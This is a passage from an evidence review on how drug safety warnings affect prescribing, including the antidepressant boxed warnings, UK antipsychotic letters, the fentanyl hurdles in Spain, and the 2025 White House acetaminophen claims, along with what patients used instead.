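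The same problem limits research on warnings as a whole. Goedecke (2018) described 153 studies of regulatory action and found that 55% measured changes in drug use, while 27% evaluated health outcomes. Few examined whether patients switched to other drugs or whether the action affected drugs or patients it didn't target.

### Why advice to avoid a use does more than advice to monitor

Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed FDA warnings and found that advice to monitor patients more closely produced only small, short-lived increases in monitoring. Advice to avoid a drug in a particular group of patients often reduced its use, especially when the FDA spelled out what prescribers should do.

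A likely reason is that monitoring takes more work than avoiding a drug. A doctor can follow advice to avoid a drug with one decision when prescribing. Monitoring means ordering a test, getting the patient to attend, reading the result and repeating the process some months later. Any of these steps can fail, and a busy clinic may have no reminder system.

Doctors can also avoid the extra work of monitoring by not prescribing the drug. Dusetzina and colleagues found that monitoring advice generally reduced use, even though regulators had asked for tests, not fewer prescriptions. In an extreme case, hospitals largely abandoned droperidol once the FDA required heart monitoring. But monitoring advice sometimes works. Two of the three articles that Piening and colleagues reviewed on troglitazone, a diabetes drug, reported more laboratory tests after the warnings.

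Morrow and colleagues tested whether explicit advice helps in general. Five of the 20 advisories they studied gave advice that was relevant to an immediate prescribing decision and applied to more than a small group of patients. Prescriptions fell by 11.1% after these five and by 4.0% after the other 15. The larger fall after explicit advice fits the earlier reviews, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the researchers chose this comparison after the main analysis.

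### Two warnings about the same drugs in Scotland

The Scottish antipsychotic study is useful because UK regulators warned about much the same danger twice, in very different ways. The first warning, in March 2004, was a letter marked "Urgent message" sent directly to all prescribers. In it, the Committee on Safety of Medicines said that the risk of stroke outweighed the likely benefit of risperidone and olanzapine for behavioural symptoms of dementia. The Committee told doctors not to use the two drugs for that purpose, and to review the treatment of every dementia patient taking a newer, "atypical" antipsychotic.

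During the immediate fall of 5.9 percentage points, fewer patients started an antipsychotic and more stopped. Within one quarter, the share of patients on risperidone fell from 12.5% to 5.6%, and the share on olanzapine from 3.3% to 1.5%.

Some of those patients moved to other antipsychotics, at first mainly haloperidol, an older drug that the letter did not name. Prescribing of the two named drugs fell by 8.7 points, but prescribing of all antipsychotics fell by only about 5.9, so other antipsychotics probably offset roughly a third of the fall. The committee had written that it had too little evidence to include the other antipsychotics but could not rule out the same risk. Prescribing of sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and antidepressants also rose, by 1.3 to 1.8 points each. Guthrie and colleagues regarded these increases as temporary and found no widespread substitution.

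By March 2009 regulators had concluded that the danger applied to all antipsychotics. This time they put the warning in *Drug Safety Update*, a bulletin with a limited circulation. They urged doctors to weigh the risks before starting treatment, but did not ask them to review patients already taking the drugs. Prescribing did not change immediately, but then declined slowly, from 18.4% of patients in early 2009 to 13.5% two years later. Fewer patients started an antipsychotic and there was no detectable change in how many stopped, which matches the bulletin's advice.

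A bulletin was an odd choice given the scale of the harm. Antipsychotics caused about 1,800 deaths and 1,620 strokes and similar events a year among people with dementia in the UK, according to a 2009 estimate. In the first three months of 2009, UK health professionals received direct letters about seven other safety issues, none of which involved harm on that scale.

The two warnings differed in too many ways to show whether a letter works better than a bulletin. The 2004 letter brought new information, named two drugs and asked for a review, and it arrived while prescribing was rising quickly. Any of these could have contributed to the sudden fall. The slow decline after 2009 is even harder to interpret, because the European Medicines Agency had published a report on the same danger in December 2008 and two English policy documents on dementia followed during 2009. Guthrie and colleagues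 accept that the link between the bulletin and the decline may be spurious, and they judge that the bulletin had a small effect at best.

In England, which offers a rough comparison, the government backed the 2009 warning with a commitment to cut antipsychotic prescribing for people with dementia by two thirds within two years. A national audit found that the share of patients on the drugs fell from 17.0% in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011, while in Scotland it fell only from 16.9% to 13.5%. Part of the English fall may come from better record-keeping, because the number of people with recorded dementia more than doubled over those years. If the newly recorded patients had milder illness, fewer of them would have needed an antipsychotic.

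The Scottish percentages have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Recorded dementia rose so much that more people with dementia were taking an antipsychotic in 2011 than in 2001, even though the percentage fell. The researchers also did not know why each patient received the drug, and their data cannot show whether the patients who stopped were the ones with the most to gain from stopping. They thought the right level of use was lower than Scotland's but probably not zero, since doctors have few good alternatives for severe distress.

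### When regulators add hurdles

Regulators and health services can also make a drug harder to prescribe. In *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with a warning letter in the Spanish region of Valencia. Immediate-release fentanyl is an opioid 80 to 100 times stronger than morphine. Spain has approved it only for sudden bursts of cancer pain in patients who already take long-term pain medication, but doctors in Valencia were writing about 1,800 prescriptions a week for pain unrelated to cancer.

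The health service stepped in twice. For ten weeks from January 2016, pharmacists audited these prescriptions case by case and contacted the doctors. Prescriptions had been rising by about 5 a week and began to fall by about 2 a week. For six weeks in late 2017, pharmacists repeated the audit, and doctors who wanted to continue the treatment also had to fill in extra forms and obtain the patient's informed consent. The decline steepened to 25 prescriptions a week.

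In February 2018 the Spanish medicines agency sent prescribers a warning letter that reminded them of the approved uses and suggested alternatives. In the statistical model, the trend then increased by 27 prescriptions a week, ending at a slight rise. García-Sempere and colleagues think prescribing more likely rebounded because the hurdles had gone than because of the letter, which probably had little effect. The second audit had ended about 12 weeks before the letter, but the model allowed the trend to change only when an intervention began, so any rebound after the audit would appear to start with the letter.

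The control series also weakens the evidence that the first audit had an immediate effect. This series tracked prescriptions for cancer patients who were taking the drug as approved. In the first week of the audit, non-cancer prescriptions dropped by 193 and control prescriptions by 152, a difference that was not statistically significant. The audit may have made doctors more cautious with cancer patients as well, or something unrelated, such as the January holidays, may have caused both drops. The change in the long-term trend remained after comparison with the control series, and by the end of 2018 non-cancer prescriptions had fallen to about 1,400 a week.

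A study from Tenerife, *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*, supports the same conclusion. The 2018 alert had a limited effect on consumption over the following year. Consumption fell immediately and substantially only after the authorities introduced stricter measures in April 2019 and July 2021. A hurdle to prescribing works even on doctors who haven't read the warning or who disagree with it. But it also burdens doctors with a good reason to prescribe, and in Valencia the steep decline did not continue after the hurdle ended.

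### A warning from the White House

On 22 September 2025, President Trump and senior health officials said at a White House briefing that taking the painkiller acetaminophen (Tylenol, or paracetamol) during pregnancy was linked to autism in children. The officials also promoted leucovorin, a form of vitamin B9 used alongside some chemotherapy, as a treatment for autism. They presented no new evidence for either claim. According to Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted* (2026), the most important study of the question had followed nearly 2.5 million children in Sweden. It found that when a mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, her children had the same risk of autism. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported that another sibling study also found no link.

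The physicians Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett measured what happened next in a research letter in *The Lancet*, using electronic records from US hospitals and clinics. According to CIDRAP's *Tylenol use in pregnant women visiting ED dropped*, they projected the trend in weekly orders from 30 June to 21 September forward and compared it with the orders that emergency departments actually placed. Up to 7 December, acetaminophen orders for pregnant patients were 10% lower than expected, a difference of 22.5 orders per 1,000 visits (HealthDay, 2026). Over the 88,857 visits in the study, this amounts to about 2,000 fewer orders than expected.

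The comparison groups make this result more convincing than most. Acetaminophen orders did not change significantly for non-pregnant women of the same age, who made about 853,000 visits. Orders for opioids and intravenous fluids did not change significantly in either group. A general change in emergency care, or a shortage of acetaminophen, would probably have affected the non-pregnant women too. The warning seems to have changed orders only for the group it named, whereas researchers still disagree about whether the antidepressant warnings for young people also affected adults.

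The response was also fast. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* reports a 16% fall over the first month, with the largest drop, 20%, in the third week. New leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 were 71% higher than expected over the whole period and more than doubled in the second week.

A separate study in *Pediatrics* found a far larger increase in leucovorin prescriptions, 1,348% among children aged 10 and under. According to CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*, this study compared prescriptions after the briefing with those in February 2025, when the drug first attracted media coverage. The two studies covered different ages and data, but the baseline probably accounts for much of the gap. A comparison with February includes any growth before the briefing,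 which a comparison with a projected trend would exclude.

The effect of the fall in acetaminophen orders on patients is less certain. Faust wrote on insidemedicine, in *Our study finds Tylenol use dropped after White House autism event*, that thousands of women went without treatment for pain or fever. Opioid orders did not rise, which is consistent with his claim. But the data do not show whether women took something else, or whether patients or doctors decided against acetaminophen. Untreated fever in pregnancy has its own risks, including miscarriage and premature birth.

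The warning drew a strong response without strong evidence behind it. The 10% fall is larger than the 5.8% average that Morrow and colleagues found for formal advisories, although emergency orders over 11 weeks are not closely comparable with ordinary prescriptions over 11 months. The obvious explanation is that the warning came from the president, who gets more attention than most regulators can. The message was also simple enough for a patient to repeat to a doctor. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the president's authority from that of the news coverage, because both came at the same time. In the two weeks after the briefing, Google searches that combined acetaminophen with autism and pregnancy were more than 13 times as frequent as expected.

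Less prominent messengers got much less attention. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists immediately reaffirmed that the drug was safe, according to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*. After the briefing, the FDA published a written announcement that substantially corrected the claims, but Barnett and Faust observed in a later commentary that it attracted comparatively little media attention.

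Acetaminophen orders recovered somewhat towards the end of the study, perhaps because the corrections had an effect, but part of the recovery may be seasonal. As epocrates' *White House autism stance tied to acetaminophen, leucovorin prescribing shifts* (2026) points out, the model did not adjust for the usual late-autumn rise in acetaminophen use. If part of the recovery was seasonal, the true shortfall in those weeks was larger than the study's figures suggest.

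## Did the antidepressant warnings reach patients they were not about?

The White House's claim about acetaminophen seems to have changed acetaminophen orders only for pregnant patients, the group it named. The FDA's warnings about antidepressants were about young people, but they appear to have affected the care of adults too. In the two years after the first warning, American doctors diagnosed fewer adults with depression than the earlier trend predicted, and gave antidepressants to a smaller share of those they diagnosed. Some researchers believe the drop in treatment among young people led to more suicides, but others think the evidence for this is poor.

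### From the trials to the boxed warning

In May 2003 the UK medicines regulator told doctors not to prescribe the antidepressant paroxetine to anyone under 18, because trial data linked it to suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), the FDA advised against paroxetine for depressed young people within days, and in October 2003 it issued an advisory that preliminary data suggested a similar danger with antidepressants more generally. Researchers had coded suicidal events inconsistently across trials, so the agency asked suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify the reports without knowing which patients had taken the drug and which a placebo.

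The FDA's combined analysis covered 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. According to The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors, about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% of those on a placebo, or about 20 extra cases per 1,000 patients. None of the patients died by suicide. A 2007 meta-analysis led by the suicide researcher Jeffrey Bridge found a smaller difference of about 7 extra cases per 1,000.

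A publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents supports the same conclusion. In its first 12 weeks, 10 of the 109 patients on fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event, compared with 3 of the 112 on a placebo. A later paper from the same trial counted 12 events in the placebo group and found no significant difference, but Spielmans and colleagues point out that nine of those 12 patients were taking an antidepressant by the time of the event.

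Both sides of the debate see limits in these figures. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) object that trial reports often combine mild suicidal thoughts with life-threatening attempts, although thoughts are a poor predictor of later suicide. They add that most company trials excluded patients who were already suicidal, so participants were at lower risk than many patients in ordinary practice. Spielmans and colleagues argue that this exclusion makes the absence of deaths less reassuring, especially as clinicians saw the participants often.

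In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants, which took effect early in 2005 and covered patients under 18. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patients' organisation, complained in *FDA Announcement on Black Box Warning Label for Antidepressants Used With Children* (2004) that the box left out the danger of untreated depression. The FDA corrected this in May 2007, when it extended the warning to young adults up to 24. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported that the new text included a statement that depression and certain other mental illnesses themselves raise the risk of suicide.

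### The FDA wanted more monitoring

The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients closely, especially in the first months and after a change of dose, but its warnings did not tell them to stop prescribing. *Suicide in pediatrics* gives the agency's recommended schedule of seven visits in 12 weeks: one every week for four weeks, one every other week for the next four, and one at week 12.

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of what followed the warnings and reviewed the 11 designed to measure abrupt changes in an existing trend. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring, and it found no increase. The Hospitalist reports that fewer than 5% of young patients saw a clinician as often as the schedule required, both before and after the warnings. The reviewers urge caution about a conclusion that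 rests on one study, according to HMP Global Learning Network, but the finding matches the weak response to monitoring advice in other FDA warnings.

Depression visits and diagnoses had been rising before the warnings, then dropped by 20% to 45% in four studies with more than 12 million patients. Antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50% in seven studies. None of the 11 studies recorded an improvement in mental health care.

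*Decline in Treatment of Pediatric Depression After FDA Advisory* (Libby, Brent and colleagues, 2007) was one of the earliest studies of young patients. Diagnoses of depression had risen from 3 to 5 per 1,000 children between 1999 and 2004, then returned to the 1999 level. Among children still diagnosed, prescriptions for SSRIs, the most common class of antidepressants, were 58% lower than expected from the earlier trend. Libby and colleagues noted that a fall in prescribing could be a welcome correction if doctors had been overusing the drugs. But overprescribing alone would not explain why doctors also diagnosed fewer children with depression.

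The decline in antidepressant use began before the boxed warning existed. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* cites two analyses by news organisations that found falls of 20% to 22% in use among children and adolescents during 2004. The advisories and the publicity around them must therefore have caused some of the decline that people now attribute to the boxed warning.

### What happened to adults

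Valuck, Libby and colleagues (2007), in *Spillover Effects on Treatment of Adult Depression in Primary Care*, applied the same method to adults. They used insurance claims from more than 85 US health plans to identify 475,838 new episodes of depression among people aged 19 to 89. Their interrupted time series covered the 60 months before the October 2003 advisory and the 24 months after it.

Diagnoses of depression among adults rose steadily from about 6 per 1,000 in 1999 to 11 per 1,000 in 2004. In 2005 the rate was more than a quarter below the trend for both sexes, at 5.8 per 1,000 men instead of the predicted 8.0, and 12.4 per 1,000 women instead of 17.4.

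Adults with a diagnosis also became less likely to get an antidepressant. Before the advisory, an average of 20% filled no antidepressant prescription within 30 days. Afterwards, the average was 30% and the share was rising. In September 2005, the last month of the data, 22% filled an SSRI prescription, compared with a predicted 53%.

That final figure is 58% below the prediction, the same relative fall that Libby and colleagues found in children. Doctors may not have distinguished at all between the patients the FDA had warned about and everyone else, or something unrelated to the warning may have affected both groups. The two studies used the same database, and Valuck and colleagues acknowledge that health plans may have tightened their rules or lost members around that time. The method cannot separate these explanations without a group that the warning could not have affected.

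The timing is also less clear than the main result suggests. The researchers chose October 2003 partly because the graphs bent there, which makes a break at that date more likely to look significant, although they also tested other dates. Adult diagnoses, for which they had only yearly figures, kept rising through 2004 and fell in 2005, after the boxed warning.

A follow-up using claims data through June 2007 shows that the effect lasted. By then, primary care doctors' new diagnoses of depression were 44% below the expected level for children, 37% below for young adults and 29% below for older adults. The fall was largest among children, the group the FDA had named first, but the fall among older adults was about two thirds as large. Soumerai and colleagues also found some spillover to adults in studies that had included them only as a comparison group, so those studies probably understate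 the warning's effect on children.

The boxed warning covered only young people, but the FDA had also written about adults. *Frequency of Provider Contact After FDA Advisory on Risk of Pediatric Suicidality* reports that, between the first advisory and the boxed warning, the agency issued a separate advisory on antidepressants in adults and strengthened its advice to monitor all patients. The guide that pharmacists handed out with the drugs from 2005 stated that both young people and adults might be at risk. Some of the decline among adults may therefore be a response to what the FDA told them and their doctors, and only the rest is spillover from the warning about young people. Insurance claims cannot show how large each part was.

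### How a warning about children could affect adults

Doctors may have become cautious about the drugs in general. Most of the change came from primary care. In September 2005, primary care doctors wrote 57% of first antidepressant prescriptions for adults, compared with the 75% predicted from the trend. The shares written by psychiatrists and other mental health professionals did not differ significantly from their trends. Family doctors treat many other conditions, so they have less experience with depression to weigh against an alarming headline. Jeffrey Strawn, a psychiatrist at the University of Cincinnati, told The Hospitalist that the boxed warnings had made clinicians less comfortable with prescribing.

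Fear of lawsuits may add to this caution. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that after a patient's suicide, a doctor who prescribed an antidepressant has to justify the prescription, while a doctor who did not prescribe one can point to the warning. The article uses this mainly to explain how doctors treat young people. The same fear could affect how they treat adults, but the article gives no direct evidence of doctors' motives.

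Some patients may also have missed treatment because their depression was never diagnosed. Guidelines recommend treating depression once a doctor records it, so a doctor who is unsure about the drugs has a reason not to make the diagnosis. Patients can also prevent a diagnosis by not mentioning their mood. If the only change had been that doctors stopped diagnosing the mildest cases, the patients still diagnosed would have been more seriously ill on average, and a larger share of them should have received a drug. That share fell, so reluctance seems to have reduced both diagnosis and prescribing.

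News coverage could have reached both patients and doctors. Valuck and colleagues mention press attention to the FDA's hearings as one possible reason for avoiding a diagnosis. Stephen Soumerai, who led the 2024 review, told Psychiatric News (*Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings*, 2020) that the warnings had spread fear and stigma among young people, parents and clinicians. It is also easy to remember a news story about antidepressants and suicide without remembering the age limit.

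People who had been treated before seem to have reacted less to the warnings. First episodes made up 70% of adult cases in September 2005, compared with a predicted 81%, so the decline was mostly among people with no earlier episode on record. Valuck and colleagues suggest that previously treated patients and their doctors were more comfortable continuing. They also acknowledge that the shift may only reflect arithmetic, since recurrent cases become a larger share whenever new ones decline.

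The data record bills and prescriptions but not the reasons behind them, so they cannot show which of these routes mattered most. For example, the pullback in primary care could reflect caution among family doctors, but it could also reflect frightened patients no longer raising the subject at ordinary appointments.

### Did the loss of treatment lead to more deaths?

Soumerai and colleagues report that three studies found flat or declining trends in drug poisonings and suicide deaths among young people before the warnings, and abrupt increases afterwards. The national study of deaths, which Lu and colleagues published in 2020, compared 1990–2002 with 2005–2017 and treated the two years in between as a transition. Psychiatric News gives the rates per 100,000 people per year:

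| Age | 1990 | 2002 | 2005 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| 20 to 24 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 17.0 |

Lu and colleagues propose that the warnings and exaggerated news coverage stigmatised care for depression and made doctors reluctant to prescribe, that this reduced diagnoses and treatment of all kinds, and that untreated depression then led to suicides. Soumerai argues that the changes were too sudden, and too consistent across 14 years of studies, to be a coincidence. However, Soumerai co-authored the 2020 study and an influential 2014 study of poisonings, so the review is not an independent judgement of that evidence.

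Spielmans and colleagues published the most detailed critique in February 2020, before the study of deaths and the review appeared. Their main objection is that the design relies on national trends, which can show that treatment fell while suicides rose, but not that the young people who lost treatment were the ones who died. Assuming that they were is the ecological fallacy. For example, a study from the Canadian province of Manitoba found that suicides rose after the regulators' warnings, but Aboriginal youth accounted for a disproportionate share of the deaths, and Spielmans and colleagues think it unlikely that many of them had been taking antidepressants before the warnings.

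They also question the timing in a much-cited 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues, which linked the warnings to a rise in US youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. The FDA ordered the box only in October 2004, too late to explain a rise across that whole year. The 2003 advisory came early enough to have contributed, so this objection is stronger against the box than against the warnings as a whole. However, Gibbons and colleagues had forecast another large increase in 2005, and suicides that year were about level with 2004.

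The 2014 study by Lu and colleagues, which linked falling antidepressant use to suicide attempts, used poisonings by psychotropic drugs, a group that includes antidepressants and sedatives, as a substitute measure of attempts. This measure can include accidents, and it misses attempts by other means. Lu and colleagues had cited earlier research to support it, but two of the researchers who did that work replied that it was not a good measure of suicide attempts. They also pointed to five other studies that had found no increase in attempts or suicides as prescribing levelled off. Spielmans and colleagues add that fewer antidepressant prescriptions should, if anything, mean fewer poisonings with such drugs. That is a fair reason to doubt that the fall in antidepressant use led to more suicide attempts, but it also leaves any real rise in poisonings in need of explanation.

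Another difficulty is that the effect on prescribing was small. In the 2014 study, the share of young people taking antidepressants changed by less than one percentage point. If the same was true nationally, fewer than 1,000 in every 100,000 young people lost a prescription. The suicide rate among adolescents rose by 2.8 per 100,000 between 2005 and 2017. For lost prescriptions to account for the whole rise, more than one in every 360 people who lost one would have to die each year because they lacked the drug. Lu and colleagues could answer that the warnings need not explain the whole rise, and that they also reduced diagnoses and talking therapy, so more people lost care than lost a prescription.

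Other causes become more plausible with each year after the warnings. The rates in the table barely moved between 2002 and 2005, and most of the increase came later. The recession that began in late 2007 and the spread of smartphones came too late to explain a change of direction in 2005, but they could explain part of the rise to 2017. Extending the old trend to 2017 is also risky. If the adolescent rate had kept falling as it did from 1990 to 2002, it would have reached about 1.5 per 100,000 by 2017, less than a quarter of its 1990 level. If the decline would have ended without the warnings, any count of excess deaths measured against that trend will be too high.

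The critics' evidence has similar problems. Spielmans and colleagues cite more recent data in which antidepressant prescriptions and youth suicides rose together, but this too is a comparison of national trends. They also cite studies in which young people who attempted or died by suicide were more likely to have taken antidepressants, even after adjustment for some other differences. But doctors give the drugs to patients who are already more ill, a general problem that Dawson and Pies call confounding by severity. The randomised trials avoid this problem and remain the best evidence that the drugs increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in some young people.

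Even if a drug causes suicidal thoughts in 7 or 20 of every 1,000 young patients, a frightening warning about it can also keep others from getting treatment they need. John Campo, a child psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, told The Hospitalist that the 2024 review makes a strong case but rests on observational data, and that he still finds the trial risk hard to ignore. Bridge called for a new meta-analysis, followed by an FDA reassessment.

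The evidence that treatment of young people fell is strong, because several studies agree and the break from the earlier trend was large. The evidence that treatment of adults fell is also fairly strong, but it is less clear how much of that decline came from a warning about children. The evidence that the warnings caused more deaths is much weaker. It depends on national trends, a disputed measure of suicide attempts and a mechanism that nobody has traced in individual patients. The claim could still be true, but no one can now run the randomised trial that would settle it.

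### The warning in 2026

The FDA has kept the boxed warning. Kaiser Permanente's patient page *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants*, current at the end of July 2026, describes it as in force. Patient Care Online (2024) reports that Soumerai has asked the agency to move the warning to the routine part of the label or remove it, and the Cato article makes a similar request.

The FDA defended the box in a written reply quoted in the Cato article, explaining that it is meant to alert doctors that new suicidal thoughts soon after the first dose may be a reaction to the drug. A doctor who instead takes them as a sign that the treatment is too weak may raise the dose and make things worse. This advice is specific and useful, but a reader could easily miss it in a warning better known for linking antidepressants with suicide.

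Political pressure in the United States is mostly towards less use of the drugs. WBUR's *RFK Jr. is pushing to wean Americans off SSRIs* (2026) reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., considers them overprescribed. Kennedy has also told Congress that the boxed warning mentions homicidal behaviour, a claim that Dawson and Pies correct. The consumer group Public Citizen has petitioned for stronger warnings about use in pregnancy, and in May 2026 the FDA wrote that it had not yet resolved the issues.

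The FDA withdraws suicide warnings when it concludes that the evidence no longer supports them. In January 2026, it asked manufacturers to remove one from a class of weight-loss drugs after finding no increased risk (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs*). Antidepressants are a harder case because the trials that led to their boxed warning did find an increased risk.

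The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced a patient card and a boxed leaflet warning for antidepressant users of all ages in *Antidepressants* (2026), published on 15 October. Patients and bereaved families had told the agency's experts that the existing leaflets did not make the risk clear enough. The agency asks doctors to tell patients to seek urgent help if suicidal thoughts appear or get worse, and not to stop the medicine without talking to a professional first. The second instruction addresses the reaction that the American critics fear, but only in people who already have a prescription, and it will not reach those too frightened to ask for one.

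### Naming a group does not confine the effect to it

Two advisories about the diabetes drug pioglitazone allow a more direct test of whether doctors respond to the group a warning mentions. In July 2011, regulators in Australia and the UK both warned that the drug might cause bladder cancer. The Australian regulator noted in its advisory that about three quarters of new bladder cancers occur in men. The UK regulator did not mention sex in its advisory, but asked doctors to carefully consider the drug's use in elderly patients because the risk of bladder cancer rises with age.

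*Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* (Kemp-Casey, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) compared prescriptions in the 11 months after the advisories with the earlier trend. If doctors had acted on the advisories' details, use should have fallen most among Australian men and older British patients.

| Country | Overall fall | Group the advisory highlighted | Comparison group |
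|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 17% | Men: 18% | Women: 16% |
| UK | 24% | Aged 65 and over: 23% | Under 65: 26% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the British one was opposite to the predicted direction. The study could have missed a modest effect. The Australian data, for instance, are compatible with a fall up to 6.6 percentage points larger among men than among women, but they rule out a fall that was mostly confined to men.

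Some of the general decline may have had other causes. The FDA had raised the same concern in September 2010, a study linking the drug to bladder cancer appeared in April 2011, and use of a newer class of diabetes drugs was growing quickly. But these causes would also have had to affect both sexes and both age groups about equally to produce the pattern in the table.

Kemp-Casey and colleagues think the wording may explain the result. Both regulators included a section of direct advice for health professionals, but neither mentioned the higher-risk group in that section. The Australian remark about men was background information, and the British caution about age was in a different section. Neither text told doctors to avoid the drug in that group or said whether it was acceptable for everyone else.

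## What did doctors and patients use instead of the drugs they were warned about?

Substitution can leave patients worse off even after an accurate warning, because whatever they use instead, including nothing, has its own risks.

### How to count the net effect

The net benefit of a warning is the harm people avoid by stopping the drug, minus the added harm from its replacement or from going without treatment.

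Suppose 10,000 people take a drug that seriously injures 2 in every 1,000 of them each year. A regulator issues an accurate warning, and 4,000 people stop taking the drug, which prevents 8 injuries a year. Of those 4,000 people, 3,000 switch to another drug that injures 1 in every 1,000, so 3 of them are injured. The other 1,000 take nothing, and their illness seriously harms 10 of them, which either drug would have prevented. The warning therefore leads to 13 people being harmed a year, 5 more than it protects.

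Now change one number, the number of people who take nothing, from 1,000 to zero, so that everyone who stops switches to the other drug:

| | 1,000 take nothing | Nobody takes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries avoided by stopping | 8 | 8 |
| Injuries from the replacement | 3 | 4 |
| Injuries from lack of treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Net result | 5 more injuries | 4 fewer injuries |

The drug carries the same risk in both columns. With these risks, the warning causes as much harm as it prevents when one in nine of the people who stop taking the drug goes untreated. A regulator may be able to reduce the share who go untreated by telling doctors what to prescribe instead.

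The calculation should use the risks of the people who stop taking the drug, which may differ from the average. If patients with weak hearts face most of the danger and they are the ones who stop, the same drop in use prevents many more injuries. The example also treats all injuries as equally bad, but a real calculation may have to weigh a blood clot against an unwanted pregnancy.

### Varenicline and a weaker replacement

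Varenicline, sold in the US as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in May 2006 and first warned of suicidal thoughts and aggressive behaviour in users in November 2007. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications*, used an interrupted time series to study use of both treatments in the US veterans' health service and in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

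In the year after the advisory, the number of veterans taking varenicline fell by 68.7%, from 32,581 to 10,182 a quarter. The number using nicotine replacement, such as patches, rose from 55,728 to 73,629. That increase equals about 80% of the fall in varenicline users, although some of it might have happened without the advisory. So most veterans probably still had some help quitting, but nicotine replacement is less effective than varenicline.

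Desai and colleagues projected that the drop in varenicline use after the warnings would lead to 454 more deaths. They assumed that without the warnings, use would have stayed at its 2008 level until 2016, so 411,712 more veterans would have been treated. If about 5 in every 100 of them had quit for good, 20,544 more people would have stopped smoking. They then applied death rates from a long-term study of people in a smoking cessation programme.

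Desai and colleagues accept that readers may find this figure speculative. The quit rates and death rates came from other groups of patients, and a British study that followed patients for two years found no difference in deaths between users of varenicline and users of nicotine replacement. Their prescription data also count the same patient again each quarter, so if the 411,712 is a sum of quarterly figures, it includes some people more than once. On the other hand, they assumed that the drug's fast-growing use would have leveled off in 2008, and they left out nonfatal heart attacks and nonfatal lung disease.

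The FDA's warnings do not explain the whole fall in varenicline prescriptions among veterans. Newspaper reports led to a congressional hearing in 2008 on why the veterans' service was still giving a "suicide-inducing drug" to patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. The service issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing it. In Medicaid, varenicline prescriptions fell by 38.0% over the same year.

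### Citalopram and a lower dose

In August 2011 the FDA announced that doses of the antidepressant citalopram above 40 milligrams a day were no longer safe. High doses can lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, which can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm. In *Outcomes of Citalopram Dosage Risk Mitigation in a Veteran Population*, Rector, Adabag and colleagues (2016) followed 35,848 veterans taking an average of 64 milligrams a day. Within 180 days, 60% had filled a prescription for 40 milligrams or less.

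The rate of hospital admission or death was 10.6 per 100 patients a year on the higher doses and 27.3 after the dose was reduced. Adjusted for 109 patient characteristics, the rate was 4.5 times as high after a reduction. The death rate was 1.9 per 100 a year in both groups, and admissions for abnormal heart rhythms did not fall. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the dose limit put many people in hospital without preventing any harm.

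However, mental illness accounts for only about a quarter of the difference in admissions. The rate of admission for heart and circulation problems also more than doubled after a dose reduction, which taking less citalopram seems unlikely to cause. Some doctors may have lowered the dose because a patient was already getting worse, or sicker patients may have seen their doctors more often and had their doses changed sooner. Rector and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out unrecorded differences in how ill patients were.

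The benefit of the limit was probably small too. *Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia with Citalopram and Escitalopram* compared older adults starting citalopram with others starting one of two similar drugs. Over 90 days, citalopram led to about one extra hospital visit for a dangerous heart rhythm per 5,000 patients, or perhaps one per 500 if hospital records miss nine cases in ten. In *Evaluation of the FDA warning against prescribing citalopram at doses exceeding 40 mg*, patients on more than 40 milligrams had no higher risk of dangerous rhythms or death. They had fewer bad outcomes than patients on low doses, but the same was true of sertraline, an antidepressant the FDA had not warned about. Doctors may prescribe high doses to patients with healthier hearts.

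*Citalopram discontinuation more harmful than gradual dosage reduction*, a letter criticising the veterans study, raises two more problems. Even 35,848 patients may be too few to detect such a rare event, and anyone killed by a high dose would have died before the study began. Psychiatric News reports that the FDA had stood by the limit after an earlier, similar study. The evidence suggests that sudden dose cuts harmed some patients, but the 4.5-fold figure almost certainly exaggerates how many.

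### Replacements with dangers of their own

In May 2007 an analysis of earlier trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to a small increase in heart attacks, and the FDA issued an alert the same day. *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia* (Niyomnaitham, Page and colleagues, 2014) examined what Australian pharmacies dispensed. Rosiglitazone use fell from a peak of 1.96 standard daily doses per 1,000 people in January 2007 to less than 0.5 by May 2009. The rise in use of pioglitazone, a closely related drug, almost mirrored this fall, and by September 2008 pioglitazone was more widely used than rosiglitazone.

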